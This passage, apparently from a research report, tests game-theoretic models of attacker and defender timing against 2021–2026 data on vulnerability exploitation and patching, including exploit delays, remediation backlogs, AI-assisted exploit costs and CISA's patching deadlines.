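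The second group may not act for some time. In one 2025 case, a group infected a machine with a program called FAKEUPDATES, and its partner began hands-on activity about 70 minutes later. The partner then destroyed backups and installed ransomware. A defender who responded to the first alert within an hour could have stopped the attack at a single machine.

The 22-second median also comes from a small part of the sample, since Mandiant saw this division of labour in 9% of its 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022. Both medians cover only cases with a hand-off, so the 22-second figure doesn't apply to intruders who work alone.

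## Which assumptions of the models the data contradict

Nearly all the timing games share a few simplifying assumptions, and data on real exploitation contradict most of them. Some conclusions still hold, such as that speeding up every step equally favors neither side. Others, such as the advantage of a fixed schedule, fail because the data contradict the assumption behind them.

### A patch is a public move

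FlipIt and the silent duels assume that neither side sees the other move. This fits password changes but fits patches poorly, because the vendor announces the date and the flaw, and anyone can compare the old code with the new. Microsoft releases most of its fixes on a fixed day each month, known as Patch Tuesday. Tenable's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday 2025 Year in Review* counts 1,130 flaws fixed on those days in 2025, 24 of which attackers had already exploited. Most of the rest presumably became public with the patch. CyberScoop reports that the releases have since grown, from 206 flaws in June 2026 to 622 in July.

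The owner's move is often visible too. The Shadowserver Foundation could scan from outside to count the Zimbra servers still running an old version, and an attacker can run the same scan.

Exploitation does cluster after publication. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) covers 13 of the large US companies to which Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Attackers exploited 221 of the flaws that these companies published between January 2024 and March 2026. Exploitation was known by publication day for 57% of those flaws, came to light within the next 90 days for 19%, and came to light later for 24%. A calculation from these figures, assuming the companies published at an even pace, suggests that new exploitation was roughly four to five times as frequent per day in the first 90 days as afterwards. The figures do not separate Patch Tuesdays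 from other dates.

Attack volume also jumps after disclosure. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, cite a study of 11 million computers in which Bilge and Dumitraş found that attacks on 18 zero-days rose by up to five orders of magnitude. But not every attacker acts soon after disclosure. For Chinese products, mostly routers and cameras, Mosk found a median of 175 days between publication and the first evidence of exploitation.

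So the theorem that periodic moves are best does not apply to moves an attacker can observe. For passwords and rebuilds, the delayed random schedule that works against informed attackers should replace the periodic one. That schedule makes little sense for patches, because an owner installs each patch only once and gains nothing from waiting a random time. A race that starts for both sides when the patch comes out is a better model for patches.

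### Time to exploit is not memoryless

The simple race, the patching queues, PLADD's main examples and Majumdar and Chavan's investment game all treat the attacker's work as memoryless. One way to test this is to fit a Weibull curve, in which the share of flaws still unexploited after t days is

e^(−(t/η)^β)

The scale η sets how long exploitation takes overall, and the shape β sets how the risk changes as a flaw ages. At β = 1 the curve is exponential, or memoryless, and below 1 the risk falls with age.

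Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, fitted this curve to the time between a flaw's publication and its listing in CISA's catalogue. They found β = 0.605 for 1,362 flaws, after leaving out 131 that were listed on the day of publication and another 131 that attackers exploited before publication. Adding back the same-day flaws, with their intervals counted as one day, lowered β to 0.514. At β = 0.5, the risk on day 90 is about a tenth of the risk on day 1.

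Other datasets show a similar pattern, although their publishers did not fit this curve. Among 2,389 flaws whose exploitation came to light after disclosure, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median delay of 298 days, with a quarter under 28 days and a quarter over 1,317. An exponential curve with that median would put the quartiles at 124 and 596 days. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 23% of the 495 flaws added to the company's catalogue were under attack by publication day, about 40% within 31 days and half within 80 days.

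According to *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025), Householder and colleagues studied when exploit code is published, which is a different event from an attack. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which keeps flaws without an exploit in the calculation. Of 75,807 flaws, 3,164 had a public exploit, and the time to publication had a median of 2 days and a mean of 91 days. An exponential distribution with that mean would have a median of 63 days.

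| Data | Interval | Shape β | Source of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA catalogue, without zero-days | Publication to listing | 0.605 | Shaffer and Voicu's fit |
| CISA catalogue, with same-day cases | Publication to listing | 0.514 | Shaffer and Voicu's fit |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | Publication to first evidence | About 0.56 | Calculated from the three points |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Disclosure to first evidence | About 0.41 | Calculated from the quartiles |
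| Householder and colleagues | To public exploit code | About 0.28 | Calculated from the mean and median |

The calculated values are rough. The VulnCheck value ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 if "roughly 200" means 190 to 210. The datasets also overlap, so they are not independent tests. Still, all the values are well below 1.

The exploitation dates are a bigger worry. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy traced 3,756 of them to their sources and found that 2,401 were the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 875 came from a machine that had recorded an attack. In their first attempt, 40% of the dates were actually when exploit code was published, because one data collector had mislabelled them.

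CISA's catalogue has a similar problem. It listed 287 flaws on its opening day, 3 November 2021, and attackers had often been exploiting such flaws for years. Shaffer and Voicu argue that late listing hides early attacks, so the true β is lower than their estimate. But listing an old flaw years late creates a long interval that never happened, which lowers the estimate, so the error could go either way.

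The risk of exploitation can also fall with age across a population of flaws while staying constant for each flaw. If a tenth of flaws take two days on average to exploit and the rest take a year, both kinds can be memoryless and the average risk among unexploited flaws will still fall, because the easy ones tend to be exploited first. For a defender who can't tell the two kinds apart, the effect is the same as if each flaw's risk fell.

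What does this do to the race? In the earlier example, exploits took 30 days on average and patches 10, and the attacker won 25% of the time. If exploit times instead follow a Weibull curve with the same mean and β = 0.6, the attacker wins 41%, because many more exploits arrive in the first few days. And some attacks come before any patch. Mosk found that the share of exploited flaws already under attack at publication ranged from 25% for Chinese firms to 57% for the Glasswing companies. The repaired formula is

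Chance that the attacker is first = z + (1 − z) × W

where z is the share exploited before the patch and W is the chance of winning the race after it. With z = 25%, the attacker is first 56% of the time. Making the patch ten times as fast lowers this to 35%, whereas the memoryless race predicts a fall from 25% to 3%. Equal speed-ups still leave W unchanged. The benefit of faster patching is real but much smaller than the simple formula suggests. These are calculations, not published results.

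*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports a more extreme result from the Zero Day Clock data, with the median time to exploitation falling from 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 to zero for those disclosed in 2025 and 2026. But the paper warns that its data lean towards fast cases, and slow exploits of the most recent flaws have had little time to appear. The zero median therefore doesn't establish that models of a race after disclosure fail to describe the typical exploited flaw.

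The ARVO fixing times showed that the defender's side is not memoryless either. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) finds that 78% of flaws have a patch before disclosure and that a Weibull curve with a shape below 1 fits the patch times of the rest, which means developers tend to fix a flaw soon or leave it for a long time. On the attacker's side, *Empirical analysis and statistical modeling of attack processes based on honeypots* (2007) timed the gaps between attacks on decoy machines and found that a mixture with a heavy-tailed Pareto curve fit them, while an exponential curve did not. This undercuts the assumption in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* that attackers arrive steadily and independently.

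### Most flaws never attract an attacker

The race and queueing models assume that someone tries to exploit every flaw. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts the number of newly exploited flaws at 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Some of the exploited flaws are old, so the 1.4% is not the share of newly published flaws that were exploited. Mosk followed a fixed set of about 103,000 flaws and found that a similar share, about 1.6% overall, were exploited.

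Flaws that AI finds seem no different so far. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 2.2%, and many of these flaws were only months old.

After the Glasswing companies got Mythos Preview, their disclosures of flaws rose by at least two thirds, but the number of their flaws that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. Mosk's counts rule out a doubling of this number but not a moderate change, and the programme was only months old.

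In the April queueing model with AI on both sides, quadrupling the flow of flaws quadrupled the number of exploits. Mosk's result seems to fit better with an attacker who has limited capacity and picks the best flaws available. If so, extra flaws lengthen the defender's backlog without adding much harm, at least until AI raises the attacker's capacity.

The order in which a team fixes flaws then matters more than how many it can fix. Shaffer and Voicu cite estimates that organisations fix between 6.6% and 27.1% of their vulnerabilities each month, which is more than enough if they know which 1.4% to fix. In the earlier example, a team that could fix 20 flaws a month and received 19 took a month on average to get each one fixed. If a ranking put every flaw that attackers will want in the top tenth, and the team always fixed that tenth first, those flaws would be fixed in less than two days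 on average.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) publishes a daily estimate of each flaw's chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. Shaffer and Voicu turn that chance, p, into a daily rate of −ln(1 − p)/30, which can replace the single attacker speed in the race. Attackers would then exploit a flaw with p = 3% before a 10-day patch about 1% of the time. But EPSS rated the additional Glasswing flaws as likely to be exploited as the earlier ones, and Mosk found no sign that attackers used them.

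### The work-averse attacker

Why would attackers ignore 98% of what is available? Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, answer that building an exploit is expensive and reusing one is nearly free. Their attacker goes after the mass of internet users, not a chosen target. It already has an exploit that works on some machines, and owners patch those machines at a rate ρ. A new exploit costs C, earns r per machine and reaches M machines that the old one did not. With a discount rate δ, the attacker adds the new exploit after a delay of

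T = (1/δ) × ln(C/r − M × δ/(ρ + δ))

The delay is longer when the exploit costs more, and shorter when it earns more or reaches more new machines. A second exploit for the same version of a program reaches no new machines, because any machine with the second flaw also has the first, so M is zero. The model therefore predicts one exploit per software version, a preference for flaws that are easy to exploit, and long gaps between new exploits.

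The finite delay comes from a condition that Allodi and colleagues place on the attacker's marginal profit. A calculation from their equations shows that, without this condition, the attacker would build the exploit immediately if M × r/(ρ + δ) exceeds C and would otherwise never build it. The model's predictions of which flaws attackers exploit are better supported than its predictions of exactly when.

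The predictions were tested on attack records covering up to three years from more than a million computers running Symantec's security software. Each observation was a pair of attacks on similar machines. The model predicts that the second attack will usually use the same flaw as the first, sometimes a flaw in a different version, and almost never a different flaw in the same version. Repeats of the same flaw dominated in every type of software, and about 20% of pairs still used the same exploit even 1,000 days apart. The earlier *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) found that an exploit lasted about two years before a new one replaced it, and that new exploits arrived in step with software updates, not with the passage of time.

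The Internet Explorer data reversed the predicted order because of a single pair of flaws in version 7. The code for one exploit was essentially the other's with the variable names changed. Attackers built the second exploit because it took almost no extra work. AI could make it similarly easy to adapt an exploit from one flaw to another in many more cases.

The data come from one vendor and date from 2013 or earlier. Allodi and colleagues concede that a shortage of skilled exploit writers, or a poorly organised underground market, could produce the same pattern.

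By a rough estimate, cheaper exploits could make flaws in less popular software worth attacking. Jiang and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures for an automated audit of the Linux kernel, which produced working exploits for an average of $1,279 each, including $359 for the development stage. RAND's median of 22 days of human work comes to $8,800 at the $50 an hour that Fang and colleagues assumed. If each compromised machine earns $1 a month and owners patch 90% of machines in six months, then, ignoring discounting, the human exploit has to reach about 3,400 new machines to pay for itself, and the AI exploit about 490. A second exploit for the same version still isn't worth developing unless its cost is close to zero.

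There is little sign of this yet. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, about 1.4 times the previous year's pace, but the most common reason for rejecting a repository was that it held no exploit code. VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws grew by 884 in 2025 and by 495 in the first half of 2026, an annual rate only about 12% higher (VulnCheck, 2026). Google's count rose more steeply.

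Mosk found that public exploit code for Glasswing products grew roughly in step with disclosures, while exploitation did not. This suggests that the main limit on attacks is reaching victims and making money from them, rather than writing exploits. AI agents that do this later work, as in the PaperCut campaign, may therefore weaken work aversion more than easier exploit writing does.

### One exploit, many targets

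FlipIt, the duels and the small patching game have one defender and one system, while a real exploit works on every machine that has the flaw. If an exploit costs F, each additional break-in costs v, and a day of access is worth w to the attacker, then the attacker's move cost across n targets is

k_A = (F/n + v)/w

The table uses the two exploit costs above, with v = $20, w = $100 and k_D = 1 for each defender. The values of v and w are invented, and the attacker's share is calculated from van Dijk and colleagues' Theorem 1.

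| Targets | k_A, exploit costs $8,800 | Attacker's share | k_A, exploit costs $1,279 | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 1% | 13 | 4% |
| 10 | 9.0 | 6% | 1.5 | 34% |
| 100 | 1.1 | 46% | 0.33 | 84% |
| 440 | 0.40 | 80% | 0.23 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 90% | 0.20 | 90% |

Scale alone cuts k_A by a factor of more than 400. The cheaper exploit changes the outcome most for an attacker with ten to a hundred targets. It makes almost no difference to an attacker with thousands, because nearly all of that attacker's costs are in the individual break-ins, but AI that lowered v would matter. The calculation assumes that the exploit keeps working after a rebuild, so it overstates the attacker's control of servers whose owners patch them.

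A company's own deterrence also weakens. Once someone has paid for the exploit, a company that rebuilds quickly has to make a $20 break-in unprofitable instead of an $8,800 one. In the example, k_A is then 0.2, well under 0.536, the level below which announcing a deterring schedule is no longer worthwhile. Many companies acting together might still deter attackers. If everyone patched twice as fast, an exploit would need about twice as many vulnerable machines to pay for itself, so fewer flaws would be worth developing exploits for.

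Extending the game to include a population of defenders and a one-time exploit cost, as in Jiang and colleagues' model, captures this. Equal speed-ups remain neutral in the table as long as F, v and k_D all fall together and n stays the same, but not if AI also lets the attacker handle more targets.

### Damage that does not grow with time

FlipIt measures harm by how long an intruder is in control, as do PLADD and the game of protection, detection and reaction, with variations. Van Dijk and colleagues had in mind a well-funded group that moves slowly to avoid notice and stays for a long time. The assumption suits that case. Mandiant's median dwell time of 122 days for espionage suggests that spies still gain something from another day of access after several months.

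Periodic rebuilding works poorly against ransomware, which needs little time. In the FAKEUPDATES case, the ransomware group started work about 70 minutes after the first infection. If such a group needs six hours in all, a spy needs three days, and the defender rebuilds every four days, a break-in at a random moment gives the ransomware group enough time in 94% of cases and the spy in 25%. If the defender rebuilds every two days, the spy never has enough time, but the ransomware group still succeeds 88% of the time.

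A simple repair to the model is to give the attacker a lump sum for each break-in as well as a daily gain. If the lump sum is worth g days of control, rebuilding at a rate above 1/(2(k_A − g)) per day deters an attacker who cannot see the defender's schedule. At k_A = 2, the defender must rebuild more often than every 4 days when g = 0 and every 2 days when g = 1. Once g reaches 2, no rebuild rate deters the attacker. The defender then has to stop the break-in itself or catch the intruder before it strikes, as in the duel.

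VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware were first discovered through zero-day attacks, so the earliest victims had no patch to install.

Researchers cannot easily tell from records which kind of harm dominates, because only five of the breach reports that Farhang and Grossklags examined gave the time from compromise to theft.

### Costs and speeds that keep changing

Every equilibrium above assumes that the players know the costs and speeds, and that these stay constant long enough for the players to respond. Neither assumption looks safe in 2026. According to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. VulnCheck's median time from a vulnerability's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

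Median forecasts of the number of published flaws were also too low. Shaffer and Voicu report that FIRST, an international association of security response teams, predicted a median of 59,427 for 2026 and raised that to 65,632 in June. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported in mid-November that the count had passed 100,000. That was still below FIRST's original upper bound of about 118,000, but a company that had hired staff for the median would have had far too few people.

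A calculation from FlipIt suggests that the players would not reach the equilibrium by simple trial and error, even if costs stopped changing. If the defender's cost per move is k_D = 1 and the attacker's falls from k_A = 2 to 1.5, the attacker responds by breaking in every 3.5 days instead of every 8. The defender's best reply is to rebuild every 2.6 days, which is fast enough to drive the attacker out. The defender then has no reason to keep rebuilding, and the cycle starts again. This happens because the attacker is indifferent between many rates at the equilibrium, so a slight change in the defender's rate sends the attacker from one extreme to the other.

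When both sides move completely at random, their adjustments swing much less. At k_D = 1 and k_A = 2, each round in which both sides adjust cuts the distance from equilibrium to about an eighth of what it was. If one side's move cost is more than about 5.8 times the other's, the swings grow instead. An equilibrium is therefore the least reliable guide to what players will do when AI gives one side a large advantage.

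A round can also take a long time. Defenders have to notice attacks before responding, and their budgets usually change once a year. CISA's BOD 22-01, which set patching deadlines for federal agencies, was issued in November 2021 and replaced in 2026. An attacker with a new tool can change its rate in a day. The sides are therefore probably out of equilibrium most of the time, with the attacker adjusting first.

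The assumption that a defender knows its attacker's costs is no easier to justify. Published prices for an AI exploit range from Fang and colleagues' $8.80 to the $12,500 budget for each Mythos Preview attempt. These figures cover different tasks, but a defender rarely knows which task its attacker is attempting. In practice, a defender can choose a policy that does tolerably well across a range of costs, which in FlipIt means erring towards rebuilding too often.

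Defenders can also misjudge how well their own controls work. Shaffer and Voicu start from experts' estimates of a security control's effectiveness, then update them with counts of the attacks it stopped and missed. But a control's logs record only the attacks it detected. A control that stops 70% of attacks and doesn't detect the rest will look close to perfect in its own logs, and collecting more data will increase confidence in the wrong estimate. Simulated attacks and penetration tests correct for part of this, because the testers know how many attempts they made.

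## Whether the predicted changes in pace appear

In recent years attackers have exploited flaws sooner, and reported patching has not kept pace. Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit fell from 32 days for 2021–22 to minus seven days for 2025. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that the median time to fully fix a flaw in CISA's catalogue rose from 32 to 43 days in a year, while the share of those flaws that organisations fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%.

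The earlier models make five predictions about pace that could show up in such records.

| Prediction | Model | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| If AI helps both sides equally, both act faster in proportion | FlipIt, races | Exploitation and patching times fall by similar factors |
| A defender slows down once the attacker's moves are cheaper | FlipIt | Fewer fixes, although staff have time to spare |
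| Losses grow with the square root of relative speed | Resets against attacks that take time | A fourfold lead doubles the attacker's time in control |
| Backlogs grow when only the attackers' side speeds up | Queues | Open flaws grow faster than completed fixes |
| Defense collapses at a threshold | Announced schedules | Owners abruptly stop defending a system |

### Four years of patching records

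The largest set of patching records comes from Qualys, which sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Its report *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) covers more than a billion cases at over 10,000 organisations, where a case is one flaw from CISA's catalogue on one machine.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, millions | 69 | 121 | 296 | 527 |
| Fixed, millions | 61 | 116 | 285 | 480 |
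| Median days from detection to fix, fixed cases only | 11 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 45% | 35% | 27% | 35% |
| The same, millions of cases | 31 | 42 | 80 | 184 |
| Open a year after listing | 18% | 7% | 5% | 9% |

Both sides sped up for a while. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of cases still open after 28 days fell by eight percentage points, while Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit fell from 5 days to −1. In 2025 the defenders' gain disappeared. VulnCheck's median time from publication to exploitation fell by a third between 2025 and the first half of 2026. No patching figures published so far for the same months show a matching improvement, so the first prediction fails on the latest evidence.

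There is little sign that defenders in general are pulling back. They fixed 68% more cases in 2025 than in 2024, and the number they fixed before CISA listed the flaw rose by 30%. A discouraged defender in FlipIt would have done less. But the test is indirect, because that defender gives up on rebuilds that an attacker can undo, while a patch closes its flaw permanently.

The square-root prediction can't be tested yet, although some available figures seem to fit it. By VulnCheck's figures attackers have become 1.5 times as fast, and by Verizon's defenders take 1.34 times as long, so the attackers' relative speed has doubled. Losses should then rise by a factor of about 1.4. Verizon found that the share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20% to 31%, a factor of about 1.6. This match doesn't support the prediction, because the two speeds come from different periods and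 a share of breaches isn't time in control. The square root also assumes that defenders respond by acting more often. If they keep the same schedule, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the attacker's speed, at least while the loss is small.

Backlogs grew faster than cases, as the queueing models predict, but only in 2025. From 2022 to 2024, cases rose 4.3-fold and the number still open after 28 days rose 2.6-fold, so defenders were coping with the growing load better than before. In 2025, cases rose 1.8-fold and the number still open after 28 days rose 2.3-fold.

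The totals show no sign of a sudden collapse, and the 2025 figures are close to those for 2023. But totals would hide collapses at single organisations, because thousands of owners with different thresholds would together produce a smooth decline. Collapses may be easier to see among the cases that stay open longest. Of the 2025 cases still open 280 days after listing, owners fixed only about 7% in the next 84 days, compared with 20% for 2024. Owners may have given up on these cases, but the figure for 2022 was 9%, so a group of more or less abandoned machines is not new.

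The clearest abrupt exits are from programmes that paid people for reporting flaws. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* mentions two that shut when they could not keep up with the backlog of reports, one run by the cURL software project and one by the company HackerOne. These defenders stopped buying information about flaws, which is different from giving up on a server.

### Four explanations for slow patching

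At least four things could keep remediation times from falling while attackers speed up, and they need different solutions. For example, more staff would help an overloaded team but would not speed up a patch that is waiting for a maintenance window.

| Explanation | Spare staff time | Fixes completed | Pattern by type of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraged defenders | Yes | Fall | Owners neglect systems that aren't worth the cost of defending |
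| Full queues | None | Level off at the team's maximum | Everything the same team handles slows down |
| Fixed testing and maintenance delays | Yes, while patches wait | Rise with the number of patches | Slow where updates need downtime, whatever the volume |
| Changes in what is measured | No particular pattern | Depend on the sample | The trend shrinks when researchers follow the same organisations with the same clock |

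Verizon's figures closely fit full patching queues. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* gives the sample as more than 13,000 organisations, whose median number of catalogue flaws to patch rose from 11 to 16. The share fixed completely fell from 38% to 26%. Multiplying the median by the share gives about 4.2 for each year (0.38 × 11 and 0.26 × 16), so the typical organisation may have fixed about four flaws both times. This is a rough calculation, since it combines a median with an overall share.

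Qualys' count of fixes, however, rose by 68%. The two results are consistent if decisions are the scarce resource. A team that approves one update for 10,000 laptops makes one decision, but Qualys counts at least 10,000 fixes.

A simple queue would also have raised the median wait, but the median stayed at nine days. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, takes this as evidence that defenders worked as fast as ever but their workload outgrew their capacity. For that to be true, teams must have handled some cases promptly and left others untouched, as happens in a queue with priorities.

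Fixed delays best explain why patching is slow in every year. A week after detection, 58% to 64% of cases were still open in each of the four years, although the number of cases grew nearly eightfold. Verizon suggested that this might be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for remediation, according to runZero (2026), whose author used to run a vulnerability response section at CISA. That comparison is too strong, because the stable share shows only that organisations kept working in much the same way, and they might have been able to work faster. Qualys also sells the automation that it recommends as the solution.

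Constant delays alone cannot explain why 2025 was worse than 2024, but a change in the mix of systems could. Suppose that owners leave 20% of laptop cases and 80% of server and network cases open after 28 days. If server and network cases grew from 12% to 25% of all cases, the overall share left open would rise from 27% to 35%, the entire observed change, without anyone working more slowly. These shares are invented, but Qualys has the records to calculate the real ones.

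Some of the remaining deterioration comes from how patching time is measured. Qualys counts the time a flaw stays open from two starting points, the date CISA lists it and the date a scanner first finds it on a machine. The share still open after a week rose by 8.1 percentage points between 2024 and 2025 when counted from the listing, but by only 1.9 points when counted from detection. Much of the deterioration therefore happened before the people who install patches could have seen the problem.

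The average time to fix a case, counted from detection, seems to have improved from 32 days to 24 in the same year. But that average leaves out unfixed cases, which numbered 47 million in 2025, up from 11 million. If each of those eventually took 200 days to fix, the averages would be 38 and 39 days and the improvement would vanish. The time measured also depends on the unit. Verizon's 43 days seem to run until an organisation has fixed a flaw on every machine, while Qualys' nine days count each machine separately.

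Even the growth in workload varies by source. According to AlgeriaTech, CISA added about 31% more flaws to its catalogue in 2025 than in each of the previous two years, partly because of better detection. The median organisation in Verizon's sample had 45% more to patch, and Qualys counted 78% more cases. Qualys attributes this growth in its main text to wider coverage of organisations as well as more vulnerabilities, but in its appendix it describes the rise in organisations as modest.

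Fixed delays probably explain most of the general slowness. Full queues probably explain part of the change in 2025, and measurement probably exaggerates that change. Discouragement has the least support, except perhaps among the machines that stay open for a year. Separating these explanations would require following the same organisations from year to year, recording the hours their patching teams had free, and plotting each type of system on the detection clock. If teams with free hours were still slow, the queue explanation would fail. If a company hired more people and its first-week figure didn't change, fixed delays would be the likely reason.

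### Fast and slow defenders

Some systems can update themselves and others need a person to plan an outage, so comparing them is the nearest thing to an experiment. Qualys examined 52 well-known exploited flaws. Laptops and other client machines, which mostly have automated patching, had median fix times under 14 days, even for flaws with more than 12 million cases. Volume alone evidently doesn't slow a defender whose installation step is automatic. Servers and network equipment took far longer:

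| Flaw in | First exploitation, relative to disclosure | Median time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco IOS XE, which runs network equipment | 30 days before | 232 days |
| ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs | 15 days before | 530 days |
| F5 equipment that manages network traffic | 4 days after | 231 days |
| WebLogic, an application server | 71 days after | 125 days |

The benefit of faster patching depends on when attacks begin. Suppose owners patch a constant share of the remaining machines each day. About 67% of machines would still have been vulnerable on day 71, when attackers first exploited the WebLogic flaw. If owners had patched them as fast as laptops, with a median of 14 days, the share would have been 3%. For the F5 flaw, the same change would have cut the share of vulnerable machines on the day of the first attack only from 99% to 82%. Against the two zero-days, fast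 patching could only have limited later waves of attacks.

Qualys chose these 52 flaws because their exploitation dates were well documented, so the sample over-represents famous cases. Attackers exploited 29 of them on or before the day of disclosure. For about six of the other 23, the average organisation finished patching before the first known attack.

Cloud services are harder to classify, because customers have no patch to install when a provider updates its own servers, but fixes that require a person to change a setting are no faster in the cloud than elsewhere. Verizon found that owners of cloud accounts held by companies' suppliers took a month to resolve half of the cases of missing or poorly secured multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. They took almost eight months to resolve half of the cases of weak passwords and excessive permissions.

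Hospitals and factories are expected to patch slowly, since a scanner or a production line can't easily go offline for an update. If slowness alone determined how attackers got in, exploited flaws should be unusually common in both. Verizon reports that attackers got in this way in 38% of manufacturing breaches and 20% of healthcare breaches, against 31% overall. But Verizon warns that differences in reporting rules affect comparisons between industries, and hospitals also report many breaches caused by staff errors, which lowers the percentage involving exploited flaws. Without patching times for each industry, these figures neither support nor refute the models.

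Slow patching also extends beyond specialised equipment. Tenable grouped the flaws in CISA's catalogue by type of product and found that, in nearly every group, more than half of the affected machines lacked the fix. Development tools had the largest share of unpatched machines, followed by the software that runs virtual machines.

### CISA's deadlines as a commitment

The closest real counterparts to FlipIt's announced schedule are the deadlines that CISA imposes on US federal civilian agencies. Its 2021 directive created a catalogue of exploited flaws and set a date for fixing each one. Agencies usually had 14 to 21 days, according to 陳 (2026), *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, an article on the Taiwanese news site iThome.

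On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced that directive, along with a 2019 one on internet-facing systems. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives as one reason that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch and its exploitation. The deadline now depends on four questions:

- Can the public internet reach the machine?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
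- Does the exploit give total or only partial control?

According to 陳, an agency has three days to fix a catalogue flaw on an exposed machine if attackers can automate the exploit or if it gives them total control. CyberScoop reports that if all four risk factors are present, the agency must also check whether anyone has already broken in. For lower-risk combinations, agencies have 14 days, 60 days or until the next system upgrade.

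The three-day rule requires much faster fixes than organisations usually manage. Verizon found that even the best organisations fix only 30% to 40% of catalogue cases in the week after detection. At a constant rate, 40% in a week is about 20% in three days. Agencies can therefore comply only if the urgent class is small and they fix it first, which is presumably why CISA paired the shorter deadline with permission to postpone low-risk fixes. The directive changes the order in which agencies make fixes more than it changes how many they can make.

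In the Stackelberg game, the attacker stays away only because it believes the defender will keep to the schedule. The old rule was a weak commitment because, as SecurityWeek notes, agencies had to report the status of listed flaws but the rule did not penalise them for missing deadlines. The new timelines are too recent to judge. Agencies have 180 days to meet them, until 7 December 2026, and FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for providers to adopt matching rules.

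A comparison of the months before and after June would also be misleading, because CISA had already begun to shorten its deadlines. AI OSINT, a small website, counted entries in CISA's public file for *CISA KEV in early 2026 shows an unusual cluster of very short* (2026). It found that 8 of the 47 flaws added by 4 March 2026 had deadlines of three days or less, compared with none of the 50 added in the same weeks of 2025.

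These deadlines start only when CISA lists a flaw, which can be well after it is patched or first attacked. The first recorded attempt to exploit the PHP flaws came four days before their patch of 21 October 2026. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 October that the federal deadline was Thursday the 29th. An agency that patched on the day of the deadline would have been exposed for eight days after the patch came out and twelve days after the first attempt. With Zimbra, the three days began about a month after the patch. An attacker deciding whether an exploit is worth building cares about the whole period in which it would work, and a commitment to patch quickly once CISA has listed the flaw shortens only the end of that period.

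The promise's effect also depends on how many potential victims it covers. Someone who builds an exploit for the whole internet loses little if federal agencies patch quickly. In the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, the ranking of patching rules changed only when attackers expected about 43% of organisations to follow the new rule. CISA encourages other organisations to adopt its rule but cannot require them to.

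Attackers kept using listed flaws. The catalogue held more than 1,500 in February 2026, and CyberScoop's account of the Verizon report says that attackers had used 65% of them, or about 1,000, in the previous year. But that figure covers victims everywhere, so it doesn't show whether exploitation of federal systems fell. Testing that would require comparing break-ins at agencies with those at similar organisations outside the rule, before and after each change. It would also help to compare flaws in the three-day class with those that narrowly miss it, which are almost as dangerous but which agencies have more time to fix.

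### How much of the trend is older than capable AI

Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, with 31 days (44%) of the fall occurring by 2021–22 and 58 days (83%) by 2023. GPT-4, the model that Fang and colleagues later used to exploit published flaws, came out in March 2023. Even for 2025, Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures. Most of the fall therefore reflects factors other than AI, such as the growing share of zero-days among exploited flaws and better detection of them.

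The worsening of remediation in 2025 also predates the latest frontier models, according to Verizon (2026), whose data end in November of that year. The load on defenders had been growing since 2022 in Qualys' records, and fix times for network equipment were long from the start.

The newest figures for attackers and defenders also cover different months. Google's counts of exploited flaws run to August 2026 and Rapid7's figures to September, but the latest large set of patching times, reported by Poireault from Moody's, dates from February. Patching may have become faster since then, because defenders have had months to adopt AI, or slower, because Microsoft's record October release added to their work. A fair test of the five predictions needs timing data for both attackers and defenders from the second half of 2026.
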